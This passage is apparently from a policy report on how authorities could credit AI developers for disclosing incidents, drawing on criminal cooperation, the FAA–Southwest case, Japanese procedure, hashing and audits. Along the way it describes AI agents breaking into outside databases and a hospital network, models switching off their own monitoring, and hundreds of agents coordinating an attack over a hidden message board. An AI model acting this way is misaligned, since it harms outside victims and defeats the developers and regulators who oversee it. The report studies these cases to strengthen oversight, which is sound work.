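A separate reviewer might also correct investigators' opposite mistake of giving too much credit for anything that helps them win. The Harpauls' committee was separate from the case team, but it too looked for arrests and charges, and gave no credit for evidence that cleared a suspect. The National Association of Criminal Defense Lawyers' *Formulating and Presenting Effective Sentencing Arguments When Representing Cooperators* criticizes office policies that reserve the largest reductions for cooperators who testify. Under such a policy, a cooperator whose evidence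 is so strong that everyone pleads guilty may get less credit despite being more useful, because there is no trial to testify at. The association represents the people who want the credit, but the example is a fair objection to any fixed measure of value.

A committee within a prosecutor's office can correct for one prosecutor's attachment to a case, but it is likely to share the office's view of what counts as useful. This matters most when AI developers disclose near misses and test results. A report that a safeguard failed without hurting anyone may not support any case, but other developers could use it to fix the same fault. A reviewer whose job is to prevent accidents would have more reason to value it.

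The court cases give little support to the idea that investigators are less willing than separate reviewers to give credit. In Harpaul, the people closest to the cooperators wanted to give them more credit than the committee did. In *United States v. Roberts* (1989), in the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, the prosecutor also said he would have requested a reduction "if it were up to me", but the office's Departure Committee declined. These cases are a skewed sample, though, because court opinions rarely record the opposite disagreement. A defendant who got credit because a committee overruled a reluctant prosecutor would have had no reason to complain to a judge.

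It is also hard to say who was right. The prosecutors knew what the Harpauls had done, but they had asked for the help and may have felt they owed something in return. Baer's warning about overly generous deals is a reason to have someone check such recommendations. A committee that refuses more often than the prosecutors would like may be doing this job well or know too little about the case.

### Southwest Airlines' missed inspections

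Closeness between an investigator and a company is easier to document. The FAA is kept separate from pilots who file reports with NASA, but in 2007 an airline could disclose a violation to the same FAA inspector who oversaw its maintenance, and that inspector could accept the disclosure and close the case without a manager's review.

After a Boeing 737 lost a large part of its hull in flight in 1988, killing one person, the FAA required airlines to inspect certain 737s for cracks. The Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General's *Review of FAA's Safety Oversight of Airlines* (2008) describes how Southwest Airlines missed these inspections on 46 aircraft. Southwest said it discovered the problem on March 14, 2007 and told its principal maintenance inspector the next day. FAA rules required the airline to ground the planes, but the inspector did not tell it to and instead encouraged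 it to make a formal disclosure, which would spare it any penalty. The FAA accepted the disclosure on March 19.

Southwest said in the disclosure that it was now complying with the rule, but it kept flying the planes, and the Inspector General concluded that the inspector knew this. In the eight days after Southwest first notified the FAA, the planes carried an estimated 145,000 passengers on 1,451 flights. When the airline inspected the planes, it found cracks in five.

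The Inspector General blamed an "overly collaborative relationship" between the FAA and Southwest. The Southwest manager who handled its disclosures had been an FAA inspector who reported to the same principal inspector, and he moved from one job to the other in two weeks. The FAA kept accepting Southwest's disclosures of missed safety directives without making sure the airline had fixed the cause. Southwest violated four directives eight times between December 2006 and mid-2008.

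The credit lasted only until March 2008, when the FAA proposed to fine the airline, as Occupational Health & Safety's *FAA Hits Southwest Airlines with Record $10.2 Million Proposed Fine* (2008) reports. Southwest answered that it had acted promptly and reported the lapse itself. An honest company could conclude that a regulator may take back credit its own inspector offered. An airline that keeps flying uninspected planes has a poor claim to the credit, but the inspector's encouragement made it harder to tell who was at fault.

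The Inspector General recommended that a second official review each disclosure before the FAA accepted or closed it, and the FAA agreed. It also agreed to bar former inspectors for two years from representing an airline they had overseen. But it refused to rotate its supervisory inspectors because they and their families would have to move. The FAA estimated that moving a third of the principal inspectors every year would cost $12 million annually, and that doing the same for all flight inspectors would cost $129.3 million. The Inspector General then suggested the cheaper option of looking for inspectors who had become too close to an airline and reassigning only them.

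A second reviewer might have caught the problem with Southwest's disclosure, because the manager of the FAA office did not know how serious the violation was. But a reviewer could not have fixed the FAA's other weaknesses. Its inspectors had not examined Southwest's system for complying with safety directives since 1999, and had not completed 21 key inspections for at least five years, so a reviewer would have found little in the FAA's own records to check the airline's account against. The FAA's internal reviews had discovered the inspector's role by April 2007, but the agency opened no enforcement case against Southwest until November. Reviewers who find a problem need the power to act on it, or access to someone who will.

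The FAA defended its record by citing an audit that found US airlines complied with 99 percent of its safety directives, according to Defense Daily's *Public Airing of Southwest Maintenance Lapses*.

That figure covers the airlines' compliance in general, so it does not address the criticism of how the FAA handled disclosures. The problems with Southwest also continued after the reforms. The Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General's *FAA Has Not Effectively Overseen Southwest Airlines' Systems for Managing Safety Risks* (2020) again found the FAA's supervision of the airline inadequate.

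### What separation costs

Reviewers who know less about a company are less likely to favor it, but the company can mislead them more easily. The Southwest case came to light because two FAA inspectors complained, one of whom had raised concerns about the airline's compliance as early as 2003. An outsider reading Southwest's March 2007 disclosure would not have known about those earlier concerns and might have believed the airline's statement that it was complying. Separate reviewers can ask investigators for background, as the SEC's do, but they then depend on the people whose judgment they are supposed to check. They can reduce this dependence by also hearing from the company, which knows what it handed over and when.

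Removing names can also remove the facts someone needs to act. If NASA had received Southwest's disclosure and passed on only an anonymous warning, the FAA would have learned that some airline had missed its crack inspections, but not which 46 planes to ground. A body that receives reports about current dangers must be able to pass on the company's name. Since the company is then no longer anonymous, it needs a use limit to protect it.

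Separate review also takes time. The SEC's case against DWS Investment Management Americas dates from September 25, 2023. The SEC's *Order Determining Whistleblower Award Claim* (2026) shows that the reviewers made their preliminary determination on a claim in that case on November 19, 2024, and that the final order followed on April 9, 2026. The separation explains only part of those two and a half years, since whistleblowers have 90 days to apply and can contest the preliminary determination. But a developer that had to wait that long to learn whether it would get credit would probably give the offer much less weight. An authority can keep the delay from causing harm by acting on urgent information at once and deciding on the credit later.

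When prosecutors seek a defendant's help but a separate committee decides on credit, the defendant can be left with no one to hold to a promise. In the U.S. District Court's *United States v. Davis* (2000), a defendant in Massachusetts tried to make the government request a lower sentence. The prosecutor replied that he had promised only to raise the matter with his office's Substantial Assistance Committee. The Harpauls' lawyers had told them they would automatically get credit if they did everything the government asked. But the prosecutors who asked for their help could not grant credit, and the committee that could had promised them nothing beyond the written agreement.

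A company would face the same problem if it negotiated with investigators but a separate reviewer then decided its credit. Before it discloses anything, it needs a written statement of who will decide, by what criteria, and whether it can respond to a refusal. Pilots need such assurances less because the FAA publishes its four conditions, and none depends on how useful the report was.

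## Evaluating information before investigators may use it

An authority cannot judge how much credit a disclosure deserves without reading it, but once the authority has read it, the company has nothing left to bargain with. *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (Arrow, 1962) describes the same problem in markets for knowledge. Buyers do not know what information is worth until they have it, and by then they have already acquired it for free.

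A company that reports its own violation can be worse off than Arrow's unpaid seller, because the authority can also fine it for what it reported. The company from the earlier examples has a 20 percent chance of being caught, which would bring a $100 million fine and $10 million of follow-on losses, so it expects to lose $22 million by staying silent. If it reports and gets a full waiver without confidentiality, it loses $10 million, but if the authority refuses any credit, it loses $110 million. If these two outcomes are equally likely, it expects to lose $60 million by reporting, so it stays silent.

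If a refusal returns the company to its original 20 percent chance of detection, reporting costs $16 million on average, and the company reports. The protection does not have to be perfect, since at even odds reporting is still worthwhile if a refused disclosure raises the chance of detection to no more than about 31 percent.

Arrow noted that a buyer who cannot inspect information may pay the average value of similar past information. An authority could do the same by offering everyone the same discount. Suppose half of all disclosures are worth a 90 percent discount to the authority and half are worth 30 percent, so it offers the average, 60 percent. The company in the example needs 88 percent and does not disclose, and neither do other companies whose violations are hard to detect. The remaining disclosures are worth less on average, which gives the authority a reason to lower its offer.

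According to Arrow, the paradox disappears if the seller keeps property rights in the use of the information. A use limit gives a company something similar, because the authority may read the disclosure but not act on it. Arrow doubted that such rights could ever be complete, because an item of information is very hard to define and to tell apart from similar ones. Investigators face this difficulty when they must show that a lead came from somewhere other than the disclosure.

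### From a hypothetical account to use immunity

US criminal lawyers often start with an attorney proffer. *Navigating the Cooperation Process in a Federal White Collar Criminal Investigation* (Jacobs and Buseman, 2017) explains that the lawyer meets prosecutors without the client and outlines, as a hypothetical, what the client would say. The lawyer keeps to a script the client has approved and takes most questions away to discuss. The lawyer then asks whether prosecutors found the account truthful and useful and what agreement they might offer. Depending on the answer, the lawyer can give a second account, bring in the client or withdraw.

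Prosecutors would find it difficult to use what a lawyer says in an attorney proffer against the client, but they may use it to further their investigation. They also write a report of the proffer, which they may later have to give to a defendant in another case. One federal appeals court ordered a new trial because prosecutors had not handed over their notes of an attorney proffer.

The lawyer can make the approach safer by withholding the client's name, since prosecutors then don't know whom to investigate. But the details of an unusual incident may identify a frontier developer anyway, as they may in an anonymized summary. A developer could still ask general questions anonymously, such as whether a near miss without a victim can earn credit.

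A written promise gives the client protection even after prosecutors know its name. Before they interview a client, prosecutors usually require a proffer agreement, in which they promise not to use the client's statements directly, with some exceptions. For example, if the client later contradicts a statement at trial, prosecutors can generally present the original statement to the jury. Most agreements, including Qwest's, also let prosecutors follow leads from the client's statements.

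Jacobs and Buseman warn that a client may say so much in a proffer that he has no credible defense left, and then get no cooperation agreement. This is an example of Arrow's information paradox. Jacobs and Buseman advise lawyers to get some assurance about the likely outcome before the client speaks, though prosecutors need not give one.

Use immunity also bars prosecutors from using a witness's testimony as a lead to other evidence against them. In *Kastigar v. United States* (1972), the U.S. Supreme Court held that the government can compel a witness to testify despite the constitutional privilege against self-incrimination if it gives up both direct and derivative use of the testimony. It can still prosecute the witness, but only with evidence from a wholly independent source. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Criminal Resource Manual 718 Derivative Use Immunity* quotes the Court as saying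 that prosecutors must prove where their evidence came from, not just rebut a claim of taint.

The U.S. Supreme Court noted in *United States v. Hubbell* (2000) that the privilege against self-incrimination covers compelled testimony that may lead to incriminating evidence, even if the testimony itself is not incriminating. This would matter to an AI developer with hundreds of millions of transcripts, because the date of one training run could be its most useful disclosure to investigators. However, the federal immunity statute, reproduced in vLex's *Chapter 10 Immunity*, makes an exception for perjury and false statements.

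Companies do not have the constitutional privilege against self-incrimination, so a developer could get equivalent protection only by agreement or from a new statute. An authority might hesitate to offer this protection because a developer could report everything that went wrong in a year and later argue that all of the prosecution's evidence came from that report. The authority can guard against this by keeping the report away from investigators and by sealing a dated copy of the evidence they already have.

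### Japan's determination officers

Japan's competition authority, the Japan Fair Trade Commission, has a procedure for keeping documents from investigators while someone else examines them. It introduced the procedure on December 25, 2020, according to *Protection of Confidential Attorney Communications in Hard-Core Cartel Investigations in Japan* (Amato, 2021). The Commission's *Template pursuant to Section 3(a) of the ICN Framework* (2026) explains that it did so because companies had more need of independent legal advice on how to cooperate after a 2019 law tied the reduction in a cartel member's fine to how much it cooperates. Companies would be reluctant to seek that advice if investigators could read it.

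The procedure, set out in rules of the Japan Fair Trade Commission (2005) and their later amendments, applies only to violations for which leniency is available. When investigators order a company to hand over a document, the company can claim in writing that the document records confidential advice from an independent lawyer about the suspected violation. If the document is labeled as such and appears to have been kept apart from other files, the investigators seal it without reading it. The company normally has two weeks to supply a log that gives the document's title and date, the participants in the communication, everyone who knows its content, and an outline.

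The sealed document then goes to determination officers in the Commission's secretariat, who are independent of its Investigation Bureau, according to Chambers' *Cartels 2025* (2025). Officers may not work on the case before or after their review. They check the claim, the labeling and storage, and whether the log contains any false statements. The document must not help anyone commit a violation or obstruct an inspection. If the document also records the underlying facts, the company must have given the Commission the same content in another form.

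A document that meets every condition goes back to the company without waiting for the case to end, and investigators never see it. If a document fails, the officer must tell the company why, and investigators may read it. Global Compliance News' *Japan* (2021) notes that a legal opinion evaluating what employees told a lawyer can qualify, but a plain record of their statements does not. The facts themselves remain available, as they do under the EU's rule on leniency statements.

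The officers decide only whether a document is protected. Japan handles the question of its value separately. According to Yoshimura's *Amendments to the Antimonopoly Act*, the Commission and the company agree on a specific reduction after a conference. Winston & Strawn's *Japan's New Antitrust Leniency Program* describes proposed guidelines for judging a company's contribution, with attention to whether its account was detailed, concrete and corroborated by evidence. A scheme for AI developers would have to combine the two tasks, because its reviewers would need to assess the value of the facts that investigators want.

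### What sealed court filings hide

US courts also seal papers about cooperation, but they do it to protect defendants. *Can Federal Sentencing Remain Transparent?* (Hornby, 2019) reports that prosecutors asked for lower sentences for 7,128 cooperating defendants in fiscal 2017, or 10.8 percent of those sentenced in federal courts. Other prisoners attack people they believe have cooperated, so many judges seal the agreements and motions or discuss them out of public hearing. Sealing hides the cooperation and its effect on the sentence from the public, but prosecutors have already heard everything the defendant had to say, and sealing does not stop investigators from using it.

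Hornby, a federal judge, objects that prosecutors and judges know what defendants received for cooperating in earlier cases, while defense lawyers know only what their own clients received. AI developers would be at a similar disadvantage if an authority kept every credit decision secret. The authority could reduce this disadvantage by publishing each grade and discount without naming the company.

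Some courts also add a sealed supplement to every criminal case, whether or not the defendant cooperated, so that its presence doesn't reveal cooperation. There are so few frontier developers that an unusual sealed filing from one of them could by itself alert investigators. A disclosure scheme could copy the courts' practice by having every developer file each week, even when it has nothing to report, so that investigators would learn nothing from the fact that a developer had filed.

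### Hashes and controlled environments

A developer can prove what a file contained on a given date without showing it to anyone at the time. It runs the file through a cryptographic hash function, which turns a file of any size into a short string called a hash (64 characters for SHA-256, a common function). The same file always produces the same hash, and changing a single comma produces a completely different one. Nobody can feasibly construct a second file with the same hash. The developer sends the hash to the authority and keeps the file. If it later hands over the file, the authority computes the file's hash and checks whether it matches the one it received.

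The hash fixes the file's content, and the authority's dated receipt shows that the file existed by that date. The developer also needs to add a long random string to the file before computing the hash. Otherwise, if the file were a standard form with only a victim's name and a date to fill in, the authority could guess its contents. With 1,000 possible victims and 365 dates, a computer could try all 365,000 versions within seconds.

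A developer could also abuse hashes by writing three conflicting accounts of an incident, submitting a hash of each, and revealing only the account that suits it best once it learns what investigators have found. The authority therefore has to record every hash it receives and require the developer to explain any account it does not reveal.

Someone still has to read the file to judge its value. In a controlled computing environment, reviewers can search logs or run a model on a machine that prevents them from copying either. Suppose a developer reports that its model sometimes switches off its own monitoring. A reviewer could run the model 200 times under the reported conditions and take away only the number of runs in which it switched off monitoring, say 14. The model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, would stay on the machine.

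Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Position*, point out that outside evaluators, like developers, have information to protect. They call a privacy problem mutual when each side needs some information that the other wants to keep private. An evaluator may need training data or a version of the model without its safeguards, both of which the developer wants to protect. The evaluator wants to hide its test questions, because a developer that saw them could train its model to pass. Bucknall and colleagues argue that current arrangements do little to protect the evaluator, and explore cryptographic and hardware-based methods that might protect both sides.

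A reviewer's searches of a confidential disclosure may be as sensitive as the developer's logs. If the reviewer searches the logs for a particular hospital's network address and the developer can see the search, the developer learns that someone already suspects a break-in there. The review environment therefore has to hide the reviewer's searches from the developer, as well as the developer's files from everyone else.

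The reviewer also needs to know that it is testing the right model. Bucknall and colleagues warn that a developer could provide one version for evaluation and release another. They suggest giving each version an arbitrary identifier that doesn't reveal how the model works. For an incident report, the identifier would have to match the one in the logs of the run that went wrong.

### An illustrative protocol

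The following hypothetical protocol combines these methods. It uses the earlier example of a developer whose agent broke into a delivery company's customer database, with an assumed $100 million fine and $10 million of follow-on losses.

1. The developer puts its incident report and the server logs in one package and leaves out its lawyers' memo. It sends the hash to a separate reviewer in its regular weekly filing, with a cover sheet that states whether anyone is still in danger. The reviewer's dated receipt holds the developer's place, much as a marker does for a cartel member.
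2. The authority signs a use limit that covers direct and derivative use but not false statements. The developer agrees to preserve the records behind its report.
3. The developer loads the package into a controlled environment. The reviewer checks the hash, tests the account against the logs and compares it with a sealed record of what investigators knew before the filing.
4. The reviewer grades the disclosure and offers the discount that a published table gives for that grade.
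5. The developer has 14 days to answer. If it accepts, investigators receive the package and the authority must honor the discount. If it declines, the reviewer returns the package, deletes all working notes, and keeps only the hash, the receipt and the grade.

The investigators update their sealed record every week for all developers, so that nobody has to ask them what they know about a particular one. The table shows three possible grades. The last column assumes that the developer bears the full follow-on losses, and gives the chance of detection above which it would rather accept the offer than take the package back.

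| What investigators already knew | Discount offered | Developer's total loss if it accepts | Accepts if its chance of detection is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the break-in | 90% | $20 million | 18% |
| That a break-in occurred, but not who was responsible | 60% | $50 million | 45% |
| That this developer was probably responsible | 30% | $80 million | 73% |

A developer that nobody suspects will usually accept only the top offer. Grading a disclosure by what investigators already knew follows Kaplow and Shavell's argument for matching credit to the evidence. The table leaves out how useful the disclosure is to others, so a real scheme might add a few points for a report that helps other developers fix the same fault.

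### Where the protocol could fail

If the delivery company's database may still be open to attack when the developer files, the reviewer would have to warn the company at once and settle the credit later. It would be indefensible to spend fourteen days negotiating first, or to return the package without telling the company. Immediate warnings require someone to read cover sheets around the clock. OpenAI's Medicare email waited almost 36 hours at an address that no one monitored around the clock. A developer that falsely marks the sheet "no danger" should lose the use limit.

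A further difficulty arises if the delivery company complains to investigators after being warned, because they then learn about the break-in from a victim who learned about it from the disclosure. Letting the authority use the complaint would defeat the use limit in the cases where a warning is most urgent, but forbidding it would mean that a victim could report a crime and see no action. One compromise is to let the investigation go ahead but guarantee the developer the discount for the grade it had earned before the warning. The developer could no longer withdraw, but it would know how much it would have to pay.

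A reviewer who has read a returned package still knows that the agent was active on July 12, and might later suggest, without remembering where the idea came from, that a colleague look at July's training runs. A dissenting justice in *Kastigar v. United States* doubted that a ban on use could be total in practice if prosecutors could still convict the witness with evidence from another source.

Japan's rule bars an officer only from the case in question. The protocol would need a wider ban, covering every investigation of the same developer for several years, because one incident may help explain another. Staffing could then be difficult if few government employees understand how AI agents work. The authority should also record every contact between reviewers and investigators. These measures will not remove the risk that information reaches investigators, but the developer could tolerate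 a modest increase in its chance of detection.

**Information the authority already had.** The sealed record of what investigators already knew keeps them from overstating it later and lets them keep using whatever the record contains. US cooperation agreements make a similar exception. According to Jacobs and Buseman, even if the government promises not to use incriminating information against a cooperator, the promise does not cover what it knew before the agreement. Investigators might fill the record with vague suspicions about every developer, so the reviewer should count a fact as known only if the record is specific enough to act on. An entry giving the delivery company's name and the date of the break-in would reduce the grade, but one saying only that "agents may be reaching outside systems" would not.

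A developer whose grade earns an offer of 30 percent learns that investigators already suspect it, and a developer might file mainly to find this out. The protocol can limit this leak by having the developer state in advance which of the three offers it would accept. If the grade leads to one of those offers, the package opens automatically. Otherwise, the developer gets the package back and learns only that the offer was one it had rejected. A developer that would accept only 90 percent could still conclude that investigators knew something, so it must promise before the review starts to preserve its records.

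A matching hash shows that nobody has changed the package since the developer sealed it, but the contents may still be false. If an engineer deleted three commands from the log the day before sealing, the hash will still match. Early sealing helps a little, because the developer has to commit to an account before it knows what the victim or the investigators can prove.

Regular hashing helps more. The developer could include a hash of that week's complete logs in each weekly filing, long before it knew which logs would matter. In the Medicare case, the authority would have held a hash of OpenAI's June logs for weeks before anyone had a reason to edit them. The hash could not show whether the system had logged every command, or whether an engineer was telling the truth about when she noticed the weakness, so the reviewer would need to test those separately.

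## Checking that a disclosure is true, complete and prompt

An incident report can be wrong even if the developer sealed it, dated it and handed it over unchanged. Suppose the agent that broke into the delivery company's customer database on July 12 also entered a hospital's network a week later. The developer's report to the authority could fall short in four ways.

| Failure | What happens in the example | What would prove it |
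|---|---|---|
| Lying | The report says the agent copied no customer records, though engineers know it did | Logs of the copying, and messages showing that engineers knew |
| Omission | The report leaves out the hospital, though engineers know about it | Logs of the second break-in, and messages showing that someone had noticed |
| Lateness | An accurate report arrives in September, though engineers recorded the break-in in July | A dated record of the discovery |
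| Honest ignorance | The report leaves out the hospital because nobody at the developer has noticed | Logs of the second break-in, and no sign that anyone had seen them |

A developer that deliberately leaves out an incident can file the same report as one that never noticed it. The difference is what their staff knew when they wrote it. Punishing both equally makes disclosure risky for careful companies, because any of them may have missed something. But if the authority forgives both, a developer can hide the hospital break-in and later claim not to have noticed it.

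### What silence tells an authority

In theory, an authority can learn a great deal from a developer's silence. Suppose the authority knows that every developer has tested its latest model for a dangerous capability. Scores run from 0 (harmless) to 100 (most dangerous), and every score is equally likely. A developer may report its score or keep it private, but it cannot report a false one.

If nobody reports, the authority's best guess about each model is the average, 50. A developer with a score of 30 would rather the authority knew its score, so it reports, and so does everyone else below 50. The authority now knows that the silent developers score between 50 and 100, and guesses 75. Those below 75 then report, the guess rises to 87.5, and so on, until only a developer with the worst possible score has nothing to gain from reporting. Economists call this process unraveling, and by the end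 of it, staying silent hurts a developer as much as admitting the worst score.

The argument fails if a developer might have nothing to report. Suppose only 75 percent of developers have run the test, and the authority cannot tell which. The untested models would score 50 on average, which lowers the authority's guess about silent developers. The guess settles at about 67, and developers with worse scores than that keep them private. Out of 100 developers, 25 are silent because they ran no test and another 25 because they got a bad result. The untested models average 50 and the concealed scores average 83, so a guess of 67 matches the average for the silent group but is wrong for almost every developer in it. If 96 percent had run the test, the cutoff would rise to 83, and the share of tested developers hiding their results would fall from a third to a sixth.

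An authority seldom knows whether a developer has found an AI incident, and it cannot fine a company just because it reasonably suspects that the company is hiding one. It can infer more from silence if it requires every developer to run the same search and file the result, even if the result is zero. The weekly filing in the earlier protocol would meet this requirement if an executive had to sign a statement that the developer had searched and found nothing else. The developer would then have to lie to hide the hospital break-in, and the authority could punish the lie even if no law required a report of the incident itself.

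A search requirement also covers companies that would rather not search. *Big Field, Small Potatoes* (2004), an article on the EPA's Audit Policy, says companies may avoid searching partly because a disgruntled employee could expose what they find.

### Whether self-reporting companies behave better

An authority that cannot check a report directly might still ask whether companies that report tend to be the careful ones. Toffel and Short (2008), in *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up*, tested this on the Audit Policy, which nearly 3,500 facilities used to disclose violations between 1997 and 2003. They reasoned that a disclosure might be a reliable signal because it draws the regulator's attention, which a company with worse problems may not want to risk. Signing a voluntary code of conduct carries almost no such risk, so careless companies sign too.

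Toffel and Short studied facilities covered by the Clean Air Act. They compared those that disclosed with others that did not but were in the same industry and had exactly the same record of inspections, violations and enforcement actions in each of the two previous years. The sample had 19,986 facilities, of which 688 had disclosed. Toffel and Short followed them from two years before the disclosure to five years after it, counting each facility's inspections and its releases of toxic chemicals outside normal operations, such as those from ruptured tanks.

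| Change after disclosing, compared with similar facilities that did not disclose | All disclosers | No citations in the disclosure year or the two before | At least one citation in that period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abnormal toxic releases | 20% fewer | 23% fewer | 7% fewer, not statistically significant |
| Inspections | 17% fewer | 23% fewer | No significant change |

The 20 percent decline amounts to 0.35 fewer releases a year at facilities that had averaged 1.7. Disclosure predicted better performance, but mainly at facilities that already had a clean record. The difference in releases between the two groups is less certain than the overall decline, because it fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.06).

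The EPA had not promised to inspect disclosers less, and a former EPA attorney told one of the researchers that the agency tended to see disclosures as a "red flag". Even so, inspectors visited facilities with clean records less often after those facilities made disclosures.

Facilities report their own toxic releases, so the result depends partly on the honesty that the study is meant to measure. A facility that starts to audit itself seriously should notice more releases, which would make the measured decline smaller than the true one. A facility that discloses a small violation to look good and then stops reporting spills would make the measured decline too large. The matching also cannot rule out another cause, such as a new environmental manager who both discloses violations and prevents spills.

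The later journal version, Toffel and Short's *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (2011), reports that disclosers improved their regulatory compliance as well as their environmental performance. It concludes that regulators seem to have been right to shift enforcement away from the disclosers.

Better behavior afterwards does not show that a disclosure was complete. *Corporate self policing and the environment* compared all 551 companies that used the Audit Policy between October 1998 and September 2000 with a random sample of 551 companies that had not used it but had been caught in a violation. The companies that disclosed tended to be larger, and mostly disclosed reporting violations, such as missed filings, rather than more serious breaches of emission limits or permits. This may be innocent, since the policy excludes violations that cause serious actual harm, and large companies have many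 filings to make. But companies that disclosed small violations and hid large ones would produce the same pattern.

The same study found no evidence that inspections and enforcement lead companies to use the policy, and concluded that regulators can do relatively little to encourage self-policing. If that is right, the reporting inequality gives too much weight to detection. But regulators had caught every company in the comparison group, in many cases presumably through an inspection, so the comparison could easily hide the effect of inspections on other companies. Toffel and Short cite earlier research in which facilities were more likely to disclose after closer scrutiny.

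For this reason, an authority should be careful about rewarding disclosure with fewer inspections. In the example with $10 million of follow-on losses and no confidentiality, the chance of detection would fall from 20 to 15.4 percent if 23 percent fewer inspections reduced it in the same proportion. The discount needed would then rise from 88 to 93 percent, and the company would have less reason to report its next violation. The EPA could use years of inspection records to tell which disclosers had been careful before. An authority for AI developers would start without such records, so it would have little basis for relaxing inspections after a first disclosure.

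### The price of an omission

Suppose reporting the hospital break-in would cost the developer $20 million, and audits find one hidden incident in four. Hiding it then saves money on average unless discovery would cost the developer at least $80 million. In general, to remove the gain from hiding an incident, the loss on discovery must be at least the saving divided by the chance of discovery. If audits find only one hidden incident in ten, the loss must be at least $200 million. If they find half, $40 million is enough.

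The ordinary fine and the withdrawal of earlier credit can make up part of the $80 million. Suppose the ordinary fine for the hospital break-in is $30 million, and the authority gave the developer $40 million of credit for reporting the one at the delivery company. Charging the full fine and taking back the credit costs the developer $70 million, so the authority needs to add a $10 million penalty for the false report. If it charged only the ordinary fine, the developer would expect to lose $7.5 million by hiding the hospital break-in.

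The authority has already granted more than half of the $70 million as credit, and may have trouble getting it back. By then the developer has handed over its evidence and can argue that it did what it agreed to do. Southwest made a similar argument when the FAA proposed a fine a year after accepting the airline's disclosure. The authority is in a stronger position if the original agreement makes the credit depend on a complete report and lets the authority withhold part of it until an audit is finished.

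Applying the same $80 million loss to honest mistakes would discourage reporting. Suppose a developer has searched carefully and still sees a 10 percent chance that it has missed an incident. If an audit finds one hidden incident in four, the rule adds $2 million to the expected cost of reporting (10 percent of 25 percent of $80 million), and only companies that come forward bear that cost. The discount needed in the earlier example rises from 88 to 90 percent.

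A better rule would let the developer correct its report without penalty as soon as it finds a missing incident, and reserve the $80 million for incidents its staff already knew about. That rule alone would reward a developer for keeping its staff uninformed, so the authority also has to define what counts as a reasonable search.

### What investigators and developers can miss

In August 2026, METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, published their own findings on the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. *Deviant Machines* (Lemieux and Abouzeid, 2026) reports that roughly 1,200 agents had used an improvised message board and about 700 of them took part in the attack, exchanging more than 70,000 messages in five days.

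Hugging Face could examine the traffic that reached its own servers, but that traffic would have revealed little about how many agents had been exchanging messages. Outsiders need the developer's records to establish this kind of fact, and the developer decides which records they get unless an authority can compel it to produce them. Full records of one incident allow investigators to check whether the developer described it truthfully, but not whether the same agents, or others, did something similar at another time.

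For a similar reason, Lemieux and Abouzeid do not use the 18 incidents they analyze to estimate how often agents break their rules.

Developers' own searches have also missed incidents. When Anthropic first publicly described security evaluations in which its models had reached outside systems, it reported three cases and missed a fourth. It found the visa applications and the false police tip even later. These omissions look like honest ignorance, but outsiders must rely on the company's account of when its staff first noticed the incidents.

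A developer could miss something because there are too many transcripts for people to read. One person spending ten seconds on each, 2,000 hours a year, would need about 670 years to read the 481 million that Anthropic scanned. A developer therefore has to rely on software to pick out the suspicious ones, and software finds what its designers thought to look for. For example, a search based on alerts from Anthropic's biological-weapons filters would have found nothing in the contractor traffic on which those filters did not run for almost a year.

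An auditor cannot solve this by reading a random sample. If an auditor reads 10,000 of the 481 million transcripts and finds no incident, they can be 95 percent confident only that fewer than about three transcripts in 10,000 contain one. More than 140,000 transcripts could still contain an incident.

Testing the search itself is more useful. The auditor could add 20 staged incidents to a copy of the logs and count how many the developer's software finds. If it finds 15, the software catches about three-quarters of such incidents, and a developer that reports four real ones has probably had five or six. That estimate of five or six is likely to be too low, because auditors will model the staged incidents on those they already know about, and real ones are likely to be harder to recognize.

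### What each check can catch

Authorities can check a developer's report against four other sources of evidence. They can require the developer to preserve its logs, or to mark its agents' activity so that outsiders can tell whose agents they are (agent attribution). They can also rely on auditors with access to the developer's internal records, or hear from its employees.

| Check | Lying | Omission | Lateness | Honest ignorance |
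|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preserved logs | Yes, about what the agent did | Yes, if the authority can search beyond the logs attached to the report | Only if the developer also keeps dated alerts and staff messages | Yes, if the new search is better than the developer's |
| Agent attribution | Sometimes, if the victim's records contradict the report | Yes, for incidents that reach outsiders | It can date the event but not the discovery | Yes, for incidents that reach outsiders |
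| Auditors with deep access | Often, but only the highest level of audit can rule it out | Often, if the audit covers the whole company | Yes, if they see internal records and interview staff | Yes, if they test the developer's search |
| Employees | Yes | Yes | Yes | Rarely |

Logs provide the most direct evidence, but only while the developer keeps them. If OpenAI had deleted its logs after 30 days, its review of past agent runs would probably have come too late to find the Medicare breach. To tell whether a disclosure was late, the authority also needs records that show when staff learned of the problem, such as the first automated alert, the ticket an engineer opened and the messages that followed. Without them, a developer can choose a discovery date that makes its report look prompt.

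Agent attribution gives victims a way to report incidents themselves. Suppose every request from a developer's agents carried an identifier that the authority could trace to the developer. If Services Australia had noticed the suspicious traffic, it could then have reported it without waiting for OpenAI's email. The identifier would show whose agent acted, but investigators would still need the developer's logs to learn why.

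Reports from victims would also let the authority estimate how many incidents a developer's own search misses. Suppose victims report ten incidents, the developer had independently disclosed seven of them, and it has disclosed 21 in all. If its search is equally good at finding the rest, it catches about 70 percent of incidents, and the true total is around 30. The total is probably higher, because incidents that victims notice are likely to be easier for the developer to notice too. The authority could not tell from this estimate whether the developer hid the three missing incidents or overlooked them. It would also learn little about incidents that never leave the developer's systems, which made up about half of the incidents by the Mitiga co-founder's count.

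Auditors can look inside those systems. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose that outside experts verify developers' safety and security claims with deep access to non-public information. Depending on the audit, this could include the internals of models, training processes, governance records and interviews with staff. They define four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which indicate how much confidence an audit deserves:

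- AAL-1 corresponds to the best current practice, and they recommend it as a starting point for frontier AI in general.
- AAL-2 gives auditors more non-public information, relies less on the company's statements and takes a broader view of risks across the company. They recommend it as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers.
- AAL-3 and AAL-4 offer still more assurance, but in January 2026 neither was technically or organizationally feasible.

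Auditors at the lower levels depend heavily on what the company gives them and mainly assess a particular system. In the example, they might confirm everything in the report on the delivery company and never hear about the hospital. An AAL-2 audit would have a better chance of finding the second break-in because it looks at the company as a whole. Auditors could rule out that the developer had deceived them about something important only at AAL-4. An authority that gives credit based on an audit today has to accept the risk of such deception, and the penalty for an omission should be large enough to account for that risk.

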